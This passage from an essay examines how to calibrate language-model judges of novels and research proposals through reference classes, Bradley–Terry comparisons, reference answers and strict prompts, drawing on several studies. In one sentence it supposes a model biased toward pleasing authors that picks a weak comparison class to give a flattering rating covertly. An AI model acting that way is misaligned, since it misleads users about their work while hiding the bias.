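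With 100 close cases and the same 30% success rate, the estimate would rise to about 23%. The estimate also depends heavily on *k*, which should be smaller the more the success rates of narrow classes differ. Under a standard statistical model, a *k* of 40 means the true success rates of different kinds of novel typically lie about 3.4 percentage points from the overall 5%. If they typically lay 10 points away, *k* would be a little under 4, and the original ten novels would be enough to raise the estimate to about 23%. A forecaster with data on many kinds of novel can estimate *k* from how much their success rates differ. Without such data, *k* is a guess, and it would be sensible to report the estimate for more than one value.

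In similarity-based forecasting, which Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed in 2012, experts judge how closely each past case resembles the new one and give closer cases more weight. Cantarelli and colleagues report an experiment in which this method produced better forecasts than regression models. The forecast still depends on what the experts count as similar, which for a novel could be plot, style, audience or the author's reputation.

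### Reference classes for creative work

The easiest books to collect are the published ones, but they are a poor reference class for an unpublished manuscript. Fox's forecast would have lost its most important fact, the 40% of teams that gave up, if he had considered only finished textbooks. The average of 4,000 copies in Kahneman and Tversky's example has the same limitation, since it describes books that reached the shops. Even if publishers bought all ten books that the agent Carlisle K. Webber might take on from 5,000 queries, and each sold 4,000 copies, sales would average eight copies per query. (Authors can query many agents, so their real prospects are better than that.)

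Published books alone also can't show which features lead to success. If 40% of published thrillers open with a murder and 40% of rejected thrillers do too, the opening makes no difference. A model given only published thrillers can't make that comparison.

Someone who wants a particular verdict on a first book can choose a reference class that produces it, such as self-published books to make the book look good or prizewinners to make it look bad. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, warns that this freedom lets people manipulate statistics. If a language model biased toward pleasing authors could choose the class, it could pick a weak one and give a high rating without inflating it.

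This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose every kind of novel has a 5% chance of finding an agent. The chance that at least three of ten similar novels succeed is only about 1%. But an author who looks at twenty separate groups of ten has about a one in five chance of finding a group that did that well. An author who reports only that group will sincerely believe that the novel's prospects are six times better than they are.

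Cantarelli and colleagues report that Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer recommend collecting a large pool of cases first and then selecting the class by stated criteria. For manuscripts, the author should fix the criteria before finding out which books succeeded. The essay on legal evidence proposes borrowing methods from model selection, a branch of statistics. These methods generally score a classification higher for fitting past cases and lower for each added detail, so a category like "crime novels set on Scottish islands" has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for its detail.

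A reference class can also change over time. Suppose an agent gets 5,000 queries a year and makes ten offers. The agent then starts getting another 5,000 a year that people wrote with AI, all of them weak, and still makes ten offers. The share of queries that lead to an offer falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a novel that ranked above 80% of the old queries now ranks above 90% of all of them. Judged by the offer rate, the novel's chances have halved, even though its rank has risen and its author is as likely to get an offer as before. If the new queries were good, the novel would do worse on both measures. The author's real chances could also fall if the agent had less time to read each query.

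An author can avoid part of this problem by using a class from a specific period, such as queries from 2021, but tastes change, and agents in 2021 were choosing from a different pool of queries. Forecasters of railway costs accept some of this risk to get enough cases, and the worldwide railway class in the table goes back to 1964. Kahneman and Tversky suggest starting with the known distribution and adjusting it for the trend, but the trend is hard to estimate while a change is still under way.

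Some works have no close precedent. For such cases, Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking a different question that allows a comparison. To forecast England's share of a future market for a new kind of city transport, they suggest starting with its share of the markets for other advanced technologies. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a similar proposal for fusion power plants. Since nobody has built one, planners would use other projects of comparable novelty and complexity. A publisher considering a novel in an unfamiliar form could look at how earlier formally unusual debuts sold. Such a class is likely to be small and varied, so the forecast should have a wide range.

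Planners are also tempted to rely on the inside view for large projects. The British government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that HS2, a high-speed railway, used detailed assessments of its own risks instead of percentage uplifts. An LSE blog post argues, based on the project's early history, that even the highest adjustments for optimism were too low.

### The dispute over the outside view

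Even people who take base rates seriously disagree about whether the outside view works for unprecedented events. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson applied it to the possible arrival of machines as capable as people. His reference class was the few past jumps in the economic growth rate, including those that came with farming and industry. If the next jump resembled those, he argued, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to every few weeks or months.

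Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that machines able to improve their own intelligence would have different causes from farming or industry, so a superficial resemblance was no reason to expect a similar result. He accepted the outside view for tasks like finishing a student essay, where a new case resembles past cases about as closely as they resemble one another. Hanson distrusted forecasts built on a new theory of how such machines would develop, and preferred ideas that had already worked in many other cases.

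In 2010 Yudkowsky complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. Each side could name a reference class that favored its own conclusion and then refuse to discuss anything else. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". For example, an author could cite debuts that became bestsellers, while a skeptical editor could cite debuts that sold poorly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the particular method they mean. The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, but people had come to use it for extrapolating trends, averaging several forecasts, deferring to experts and dismissing claims that sounded strange. Some of those methods may be good, but the evidence for reference class forecasting doesn't automatically support them. His advice would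 also help with judging manuscripts. An author can't easily argue with someone who says that, on the outside view, a novel will probably fail, but can ask which books were counted if told that three of ten similar debuts found an agent.

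## Judging works in groups and in pairs

The easiest way to use a reference class is to describe it to the model and ask where the case falls. Rilke and Sliwka tested this in three studies, in which GPT-5-mini rated company executives, job applications, and the workers from Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment. The researchers also varied how many executives or applications the model saw at once.

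### Executives and job applications

For each company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, the prompt named the chief executive and asked for a rating of their performance in 2024. It gave no information about how they had performed. One version used a verbal scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). The other defined each point as a fifth of the reference class, so a 5 meant the best 20% of S&P 500 chief executives and a 1 the worst 20%.

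On the verbal scale, about 60% of the executives got a 3 ("Meets Expectations") and very few got less. Those ratings could be fair, because nobody has defined what to expect of a chief executive. The scale of fifths is easier to check because a fifth of the executives must belong at each point, which makes the correct average 3. The model's ratings averaged 3.57, with 3.4% of the executives in the second-lowest fifth and 0.2% (one person) in the lowest.

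Rilke and Sliwka then divided the executives into random groups of three or five and asked the model to rate everyone in a group at once. The ratings became more varied, but mainly because the model gave more 4s and 5s. In groups of five, it put only 0.8% of the executives in the bottom fifth, or four people when there should have been about a hundred.

Nobody knows which executives did best, so the more varied ratings may not have been more accurate. The job applications allow a better test because the researchers set their quality in advance. They had GPT-5-mini write 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, with the quality of each application chosen at random from five levels, from the bottom fifth of applicants to the top fifth. A weak applicant for a business analyst job had "used Excel a bit", while a strong one had built data pipelines and improved forecasts by up to 15%.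 A separate run of GPT-5-mini then rated the applications without being given their levels.

The table gives the results of both studies. The error is the average distance between the rating and the planted level. The averages for applications rest on the assumption that the planted levels averaged 3.

| | One at a time | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, verbal scale: average | 3.41 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
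| Executives, fifths: average | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Applications, verbal scale: average | 3.71 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Applications, fifths: average | 3.68 | 3.58 | 3.19 |
| Applications, verbal scale: error | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Applications, fifths: error | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Even when the model saw applications one at a time, its error was below the 1.2 it would have had by giving every application a 3, so it could tell good applications from bad ones. Groups of five cut its error by about a third on the verbal scale and by almost a quarter on the scale of fifths. Groups of three helped only on the verbal scale. With groups of five and the scale of fifths, the model put roughly 20% of the applications at each level, as it should have.

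This was a fairly easy test. The same model wrote and rated the applications, so both steps relied on its own idea of what a bottom-fifth application looks like. Real applicants usually try to hide their weaknesses, but the model had instructions to show them. The writing prompt, as printed, describes the second-best level as the "second-worst quality tier", which may have made some of the good applications worse than intended.

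Seeing cases in groups lowered the ratings of applications but raised those of executives. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger. In their account, it spread out the executives' ratings, which had bunched in the middle, and lowered the applications' ratings, which had been too high. This explanation doesn't fit the executives' ratings on the scale of fifths, which were already 0.57 too high and rose further.

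The difference may instead come from the information in the prompt. With five applications in one prompt, the model could compare the vague one with the specific one and see what the vague one lacked. Listing five executives' names together added no information about how they performed. If this explanation is right, grouping should help with manuscripts, as long as the model gets the text and not just a title and an author.

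Unusually weak or strong members of a group can also distort the ratings of the others. Rilke and Sliwka did not report whether an application scored higher when it shared a prompt with poor ones. A user can limit this problem by showing every manuscript with the same four anchor works, so that only the manuscript changes.

### Percentile instructions and known distributions

Telling a model that 1 means the bottom fifth defines the rating, but it doesn't describe a bottom-fifth executive. To apply the definition, the model needs information about how well the 500 executives did as a group and how well this one did. It also answers each request separately, so it can't detect that it has given 300 ratings without a 1.

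A lack of information would be enough to keep the model from using the lowest rating. If a judge knows almost nothing about an executive, the safest guess is a 3, and a judge that always guesses 3 will leave the bottom fifth empty. But its average will be 3, not the model's 3.57. Missing information can therefore explain why the executives' ratings bunched together, but not why they were too high.

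For the typing workers, the prompt did include the distribution. Like the human supervisors, the model was given the workers' average (42.5%) and standard deviation (15.5 points), along with one worker's result on one page of ten images. If the workers' results follow a bell curve, the bottom fifth ends at about 29.5% and the next fifth at about 38.6%. With these figures, a judge who estimates a worker's performance can tell which fifth it falls in.

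Suppose a worker got three images right. One page is a small sample, so the best estimate of the worker's overall performance lies somewhere between 30% and the average of 42.5%. When Rilke and Sliwka asked for a percentage, the model's answers followed this line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page)

This worker's rating is 36%, which is in the second-lowest fifth. The formula is equivalent to starting at the average and moving 52.5% of the way toward the page's result. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same kind of correction for intuitive forecasts, and the model applied it without being told to.

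When the model rated the workers in fifths, the leniency and the bunching both disappeared, even though it saw only one worker at a time. On the verbal scale, it was much less lenient than in the other studies but still gave 56.5% of the workers the middle rating. The prompt didn't specify whether 36% counted as "Meets Expectations" or "Needs Improvement". The model needed a definition of each rating as well as the distribution.

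The model was also more accurate than the human supervisors. After adjusting for how unrepresentative each page was, its average error was 8.9 points smaller than theirs without a bonus at stake and 12.6 points smaller with one. This is partly because supervisors who saw the same result often gave quite different ratings. But the task was close to arithmetic, and a spreadsheet with the right formula would have done as well, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a model can judge writing.

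The worker study also changed two things at once by giving the model both the distribution and an objective measure of each worker. The distribution alone might not help it judge a novel. Suppose experts' scores for similar manuscripts average 40 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the prompt includes these figures. A model whose own impression of the novel is 75 might then place it in the top 1%. If the model gives most manuscripts about 75, it will place most of them there. This problem didn't arise with the workers' ratings because the page result and the distribution used the same units.

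All three studies used a single small model, and such results can become outdated quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford project in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker.

### Placing a work by pairwise comparison

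Comparing a manuscript with anchor works puts both on the same scale, since the manuscript's position depends on how often it wins. Bradley–Terry, the method that Bao and colleagues used to train their judge, can turn those wins into a position. If θᵢ is the strength of work *i*, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Suppose three anchor works have strengths of −1, 0 and 1. Every agent rejected the weakest after reading only the query, the middle one got requests but no offers, and the strongest found an agent. A model compares a new manuscript with each anchor ten times. The new manuscript wins 8 times against the weakest, 6 against the middle one and 3 against the strongest, or 17 times in all.

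The best estimate of the manuscript's strength, θ, is the value at which the formula gives 17 expected wins. A strength of 0 gives 7.3 + 5 + 2.7 = 15, which is too few, and a strength of 0.5 gives about 18.2, which is too many. A strength of 0.31 gives 7.9 + 5.8 + 3.3 = 17. The manuscript is therefore a little stronger than the one that got requests but no offers, and clearly weaker than the one that found an agent.

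With only thirty comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.4, so a 95% range runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.1, and the manuscript could be slightly better than the strongest anchor. Four times as many comparisons would halve the range if they were independent. But repeated comparisons of the same two texts by the same model aren't independent, because any mistaken preference the model has will affect every answer. Using ten different anchor works at each level would be better than using one anchor ten times.

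When a manuscript is compared with each anchor the same number of times, the estimate depends only on its total number of wins. A manuscript that won 6, 6 and 5 times would also get 0.31. But a user should then suspect that the model can't tell the anchors apart, because the manuscript did almost as well against the strongest anchor as against the weakest.

Range compression can also occur in pairwise comparisons. A judge that chose at random would give each manuscript about 15 wins and a strength of about 0, so every manuscript would look like the middle anchor. A judge only somewhat better than chance will also pull strong and weak manuscripts toward the middle. The user can check for this by having the model compare the anchors with one another. The better of two neighboring anchors should win 73% of the time, and the strongest should beat the weakest 88% of the time.

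The anchors also give the strengths their meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two strengths, so adding 5 to every θ changes none of the probabilities. If a model ranks a hundred manuscripts against one another, the same results could come from a hundred brilliant novels or a hundred bad ones. Adding even one manuscript that agents had already turned down would show how many of the hundred the model prefers to it.

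### Order, cycles and cost

A model's choice between two works can depend on which it reads first. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between research proposals, and swapping the order changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a model gives manuscript A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 35% when it comes second. The average is 47.5%, which puts B slightly ahead, but a user who asked only once, with A first, would have concluded that A was better. On the Bradley–Terry scale, coming first is worth about 0.5 here, half the distance between neighboring anchors in the example.

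Averaging the answers from both orders removes this advantage, but it doesn't make the judge any better. In TASTE, the models whose answers shifted most with the order also tended to agree least with human researchers, even after averaging. When a model detects little difference between two proposals, it may choose mostly by their order.

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some cycles are noise. If three works are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. Even for works with strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the formula predicts a cycle about 13% of the time.

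If the same cycle recurs whichever work in each pair is shown first, the judge is probably using different standards for different pairs. It may prefer A to B for the prose, B to C for the plot and C to A for the originality. Bradley–Terry would give all three the same strength, since each has one win and one loss, and this would hide the fact that the judge consistently preferred one work in each pair. Asking about prose, plot and originality separately should reduce such cycles.

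A comparison reveals more when the two works are closely matched. If a work has probability *p* of winning, the information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for evenly matched works but only about 0.045 when one is stronger by 3 in log-odds, so one even comparison gives as much information as five or six lopsided ones. The novelist who calibrated ChatGPT with one of her favorite books had this problem, because an average first page and a terrible one would both lose to it nearly every time. If a manuscript beats every anchor every time, the estimate of its quality has no upper limit, and the user learns only that stronger anchors are needed.

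A user can compare the manuscript with the middle anchor first, then with a stronger or weaker one depending on the result. With seven anchors in order, three comparisons are enough to place a manuscript if the judge never makes a mistake. But if each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, all three will be right about a third of the time (0.7³), so repeating the comparisons near the final position is worthwhile.

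Comparing every manuscript with every other one takes many requests. A hundred manuscripts form 4,950 pairs, which means 9,900 requests if the model sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each manuscript with five anchors, also in both orders, takes 1,000 requests, and rating the manuscripts in groups of five takes only 20. Anchors also let a user place one new manuscript without comparing it with all the earlier ones.

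### Tests of research judgment

Research proposals, like unpublished manuscripts, have to be chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. For TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. Their instructions tied the scale to two reference classes. A 1 meant a proposal was comparable to typical output from a language model, and a 5 meant it was comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher.

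Even with these definitions, the researchers at first agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. After the discussions, agreement with researchers who had not been in the same conversation reached 68%, but only for judgments that the researcher felt strongly confident about.

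Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the preferences, based on scores for the two proposals that often came from different people. Among the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models' scores were consistent with guessing. Fable 5's overall score isn't strong evidence of skill either, because if all 19 models had guessed on 92 independent pairs, the best score would be about 60% on average.

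The 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions provide better evidence. Fable 5 got 69% of these right, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing. Its total was 60%, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A model could make the same mistake by judging a novel on how well it matches the author's description.

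Fable 5 was barely more accurate at choosing between two proposals than at scoring them separately, where it got 58% right. In the study by Bao and colleagues, judges did much worse with separate scores, but those scores were often tied. Fable 5 gave its scores to two decimal places, so there were probably few ties. This supports the idea that pairwise comparison helps largely by forcing a choice, and that finer scores can sometimes have the same effect with half the reading.

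The test is a limited comparison between models and people, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments while each model answered alone. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for their first reading of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One reader commented under *TASTE* that neither side had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

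Tests in other fields have had similar results. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to sort short descriptions of management research into four levels of quality, and the models barely beat chance. Models the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did better. In *TastyBench*, an early test from 2025, models compared summaries of papers in pairs and were poor at predicting which paper would gain citations faster. Its creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good research.

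*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) studied how models rank their own ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. They ranked each set of five before other models ran the experiments. Three model auditors then ranked the experiments by research value after seeing the results.

A model's top choice matched the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% range −8 to 15). The top choice was also the experiment written first in 47% of the lists. Position alone may not explain this, because the models tended to begin with obvious experiments, which the auditors also liked. There were no human judges, and two of the three auditors were also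 among the models in the study, so a shared preference could make the rankings look better than they are.

Kanke's results also show that an experiment can rank first on a list without being good. Muse Spark 1.3, working alone, produced seven ranked lists, but the auditors considered only one experiment across all of them sound, valuable and new. At least six of its seven first choices therefore fell short of that standard.

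The models' forecasts were more useful than their rankings. Before the experiments ran, each model gave a probability that each of its results would pass a threshold it had set. Kanke scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if not). Lower is better. The models' own forecasts scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast for every experiment. Averaging the forecasts of six models that had read only the paper and the proposals scored 0.179. A user who wants a second opinion on a manuscript may therefore do better to average the judgments of several different models than to run one model with more reasoning.

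Models do much better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) as the best expert on each problem, measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score.

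TasteVal also measures how good a solution is, not just which solution is better. Jaffe and Sherburn convert each score *y* to (*y* − naive)/(expert − naive), where "naive" is the score of a deliberately simple solution and "expert" is the best human score. A score halfway between the two becomes 0.5. The two reference solutions serve as anchor works, but a program measures the distance to them, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

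Designing good experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing a good problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

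## Reference answers, scored examples and score corrections

Ranking a manuscript against other works takes extra reading and requires works whose standing is known. People often try easier ways to improve a single rating, such as adding a correct answer or a scored example to the prompt, telling the judge to be strict, or adjusting its scores afterward.

### Reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer to the question that the judged work addresses. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages, with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges credited too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human annotations.

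Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, traced the problem to whether the judge can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered these and 40 questions on math and reasoning. Experts marked the answers right or wrong, and then five of the models marked them too. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa with the experts, when it marked single answers, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Giving it an expert's reference answer raised these figures to 0.59 and 0.81.

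Without a reference, a judge has to work out the answer itself, and if it gets the answer wrong, it may accept the same mistake in the response it is judging. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference therefore didn't help on the questions it couldn't answer, where its kappa was 0.13.

Krumdick and colleagues also compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

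| Reference answer | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert's answer, edited to make it wrong | 0.21 |

A model can evidently write a good reference answer, but only if a person checks it. The researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

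A judge that follows a wrong reference will reject right answers, which explains much of the low figure in the last row. But the judges approved some answers that contradicted the reference, mostly because they wrongly claimed that the two agreed. In a few cases, the judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

Overruling the reference answer does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong or out of date. If an accounting rule changed after the judge was trained, the judge might mark the new treatment as an error even though the reference says it is correct. Judges grade much less reliably when a reference contradicts what they learned in training, and rewording the prompt doesn't dependably fix this.

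A reference can also make a generous judge strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official ones and agreed with human markers 88% of the time. Nearly all its errors were rejections. It rejected about 15% of the answers the markers had accepted and approved about 3% of those they had rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were accurate but less specific than the official ones.

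References work best for exams, where somebody has already decided what a good answer contains. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the judges had a full rubric, and cheap models graded as well as expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges began to disagree. Nearly all the rubric's benefit came from the official answer in it.

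### Works with no single right answer

A novel can't have a reference answer, because two good novels that start from the same premise may share no characters, events or sentences. A judge that scored a manuscript by its similarity to a reference novel would mark it down for the differences that made it original. Matching can be a problem even in law, where the questions are narrower. The judge in *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, assesses how well an essay agrees with the official solution, so a sound argument that takes another route could lose marks. MT-Bench uses references by default for its math and reasoning questions, but not for tasks like writing a travel blog post about Hawaii.

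News summaries are a useful middle case because an article can have many acceptable summaries, but the facts in them are either right or wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries and varied what the judges saw. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565, and one that also saw a correct reference summary scored 0.552.

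Showing a judge the original article increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding a reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as mistakes, even when the article supported them.

Some questions about a novel have right answers, such as whether the synopsis matches the plot or whether a character's age stays consistent. For these, the manuscript is the best thing to show the judge, though the judge may not need all of it. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% of the errors it caught with the whole source.

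Their results also give authors a reason to be careful about revising on a model's advice. In one experiment, a model wrote text to explicit instructions, then revised it using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen those instructions. The share of requirements the text met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. An author who asks for a critique without mentioning the intended readers or the genre may get similarly unhelpful suggestions.

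### Scored examples

A user can also show the judge another work with its score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 requests, each with four answers, one known to be the best. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It got a request right only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three.

The researchers added a scored example to the prompt, which could be a strong answer, a weak one, one of each, or an answer from a different category of task. They also tried adding a single sentence about what mattered for the task, such as whether the mathematical reasoning was valid. The table shows how often the judge was right with one score per answer and with the average of eight. (The figure for the pair of examples with one score is approximate, because it comes from the results for the separate categories.)

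| Added to the prompt | One score | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Strong example | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |
| Weak example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One strong and one weak | about 73% | 81.3–81.7% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | 81.3–81.7% |
| One sentence of criteria | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points. The examples helped a little when the judge scored each answer once and not at all when the researchers averaged eight scores. An example from another category did as well as a strong one from the same category, so the judge probably wasn't learning what a good answer to that kind of request looks like.

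Averaging eight scores cost 5 times as much as scoring once. Adding a weak example raised this to 5.6 times, while adding the sentence of criteria raised it to 5.3 times and improved the results. Averaging also cut the share of tied requests from 20.4% to 4.5%, which probably explains much of its benefit. A user on a budget could average eight scores from a smaller model. With the sentence of criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 85.8% of the time at 1.3 times the cost of a single round with GPT-5.4.

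This experiment couldn't show whether examples reduce leniency, because an example that lowered all four scores by two points would have left the winner unchanged. The scores on the examples came from GPT-5.4, so they carried no information about how an expert would use the scale.

The few tests of examples that looked at leniency are discouraging. GPT-5-mini still overrated weak papers when Zhu and colleagues put anchor papers in its prompt. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 saw three scored examples and then judged a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 for human raters. For whether the answers stuck to the supplied documents, the averages were almost the same, at 1.67 and 1.63. Nobody ran the judge without the examples, so the examples may have reduced its leniency without removing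 it.

In principle, two scored examples can give a judge more information than one. In the earlier example, experts scored five manuscripts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a model scored them 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. If the model were shown one anchor work that experts gave a 5 and that it would have given a 7, it could infer that its scores are two points too high and lower them to 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its average would then match the experts' average, but its scores would still be too close together.

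Suppose the model is also given a weak anchor work that experts scored 2 and that it would have scored 6. One point on its scale now corresponds to three on theirs, so it should spread its scores out as well as lower them. Lail and Markham's two examples couldn't reveal this difference in scale, because the model itself had scored them.

### When an earlier score misleads

Judges may also see uninformative scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven models by more than chance could easily explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and it passed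 22 percentage points fewer texts. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

Lowering a score in response to the note can be reasonable, because the models couldn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would suggest that another reader had found a problem. But a sensible judge would react more to a 1 than to a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's score fell from 5 to about 4.4, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. Just calling the piece a revision lowered the score to 4.8.

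On a second text, a lower earlier score did lower GPT-4.1's rating further. The researchers tested two remedies on this text. The note lowered the rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when the model had to reason through each criterion first, and by 0.46 when the prompt told it to ignore earlier scores.

The warning worked better in a test on real business data. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories of compliance with the rules. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a wrong label from a supposed earlier check. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was there.

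A scored example helps a judge when the score belongs to another work that the judge can read and comes from the standard the user cares about. The example then shows what kind of writing earns a 4. A bare earlier score for the manuscript itself comes with no evidence, so the judge can't tell whether it is reliable.

Writers can create this problem by accident when they paste a second draft into the same conversation, which leaves the first draft's score in view. Mentioning a rating from an editor or another chatbot has much the same effect. Starting a new conversation avoids both. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low earlier scores, so their results don't show whether a high one would raise a rating.

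### Strict instructions

Telling a judge to be harsh is easy. The strict prompt in SoundnessBench made the twelve models reject many more research proposals, both sound and unsound. Its effect on a judge's accuracy depended on how lenient the judge was to begin with. In this table, recall on unsound proposals is the share the model rejected, and recall on sound proposals is the share it approved. Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary prompt and then for the strict one.

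| Model | Recall, unsound (%) | Recall, sound (%) | Average recall (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 / 72.2 | 97.2 / 66.4 | 62.7 / 69.3 | 1.33 / 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 / 76.4 | 98.1 / 60.4 | 58.9 / 68.4 | 1.22 / 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 / 39.3 | 99.4 / 76.1 | 50.7 / 57.7 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 / 94.4 | 94.8 / 18.8 | 66.0 / 56.6 | 1.30 / 0.70 |
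| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 / 100 | 74.6 / 0 | 69.6 / 50.0 | 1.04 / – |
| Average of all twelve | 26.0 / 80.1 | 91.8 / 36.2 | 58.9 / 58.2 | |

The last column comes from applying a standard model of detection to the study's figures and isn't in the study itself. The model assumes that a judge in effect gives each proposal an internal score and approves those above a cutoff, and that the scores of sound and unsound proposals form two bell curves of equal width. The two approval rates then give the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations. Moving the cutoff changes both approval rates but not this distance, so the distance measures how well the judge tells sound proposals from unsound ones.

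By this measure, the strict prompt didn't make any model better at telling them apart. The separation rose by no more than about 0.05 in any of the ten models for which it can be calculated, and fell in most. Opus and Gemini 3 Flash had higher average recall with the strict prompt because their cutoffs had been far too low. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 had started with better cutoffs, and the strict prompt pushed those cutoffs much too high.

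The right amount of strictness also depends on how much of the work is bad. Ho and colleagues' published figures imply that the human researchers who judged 327 proposals considered about 74% of them unsound. On these proposals, the strict prompt raised the models' average accuracy from about 50% to 71%, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 74%.

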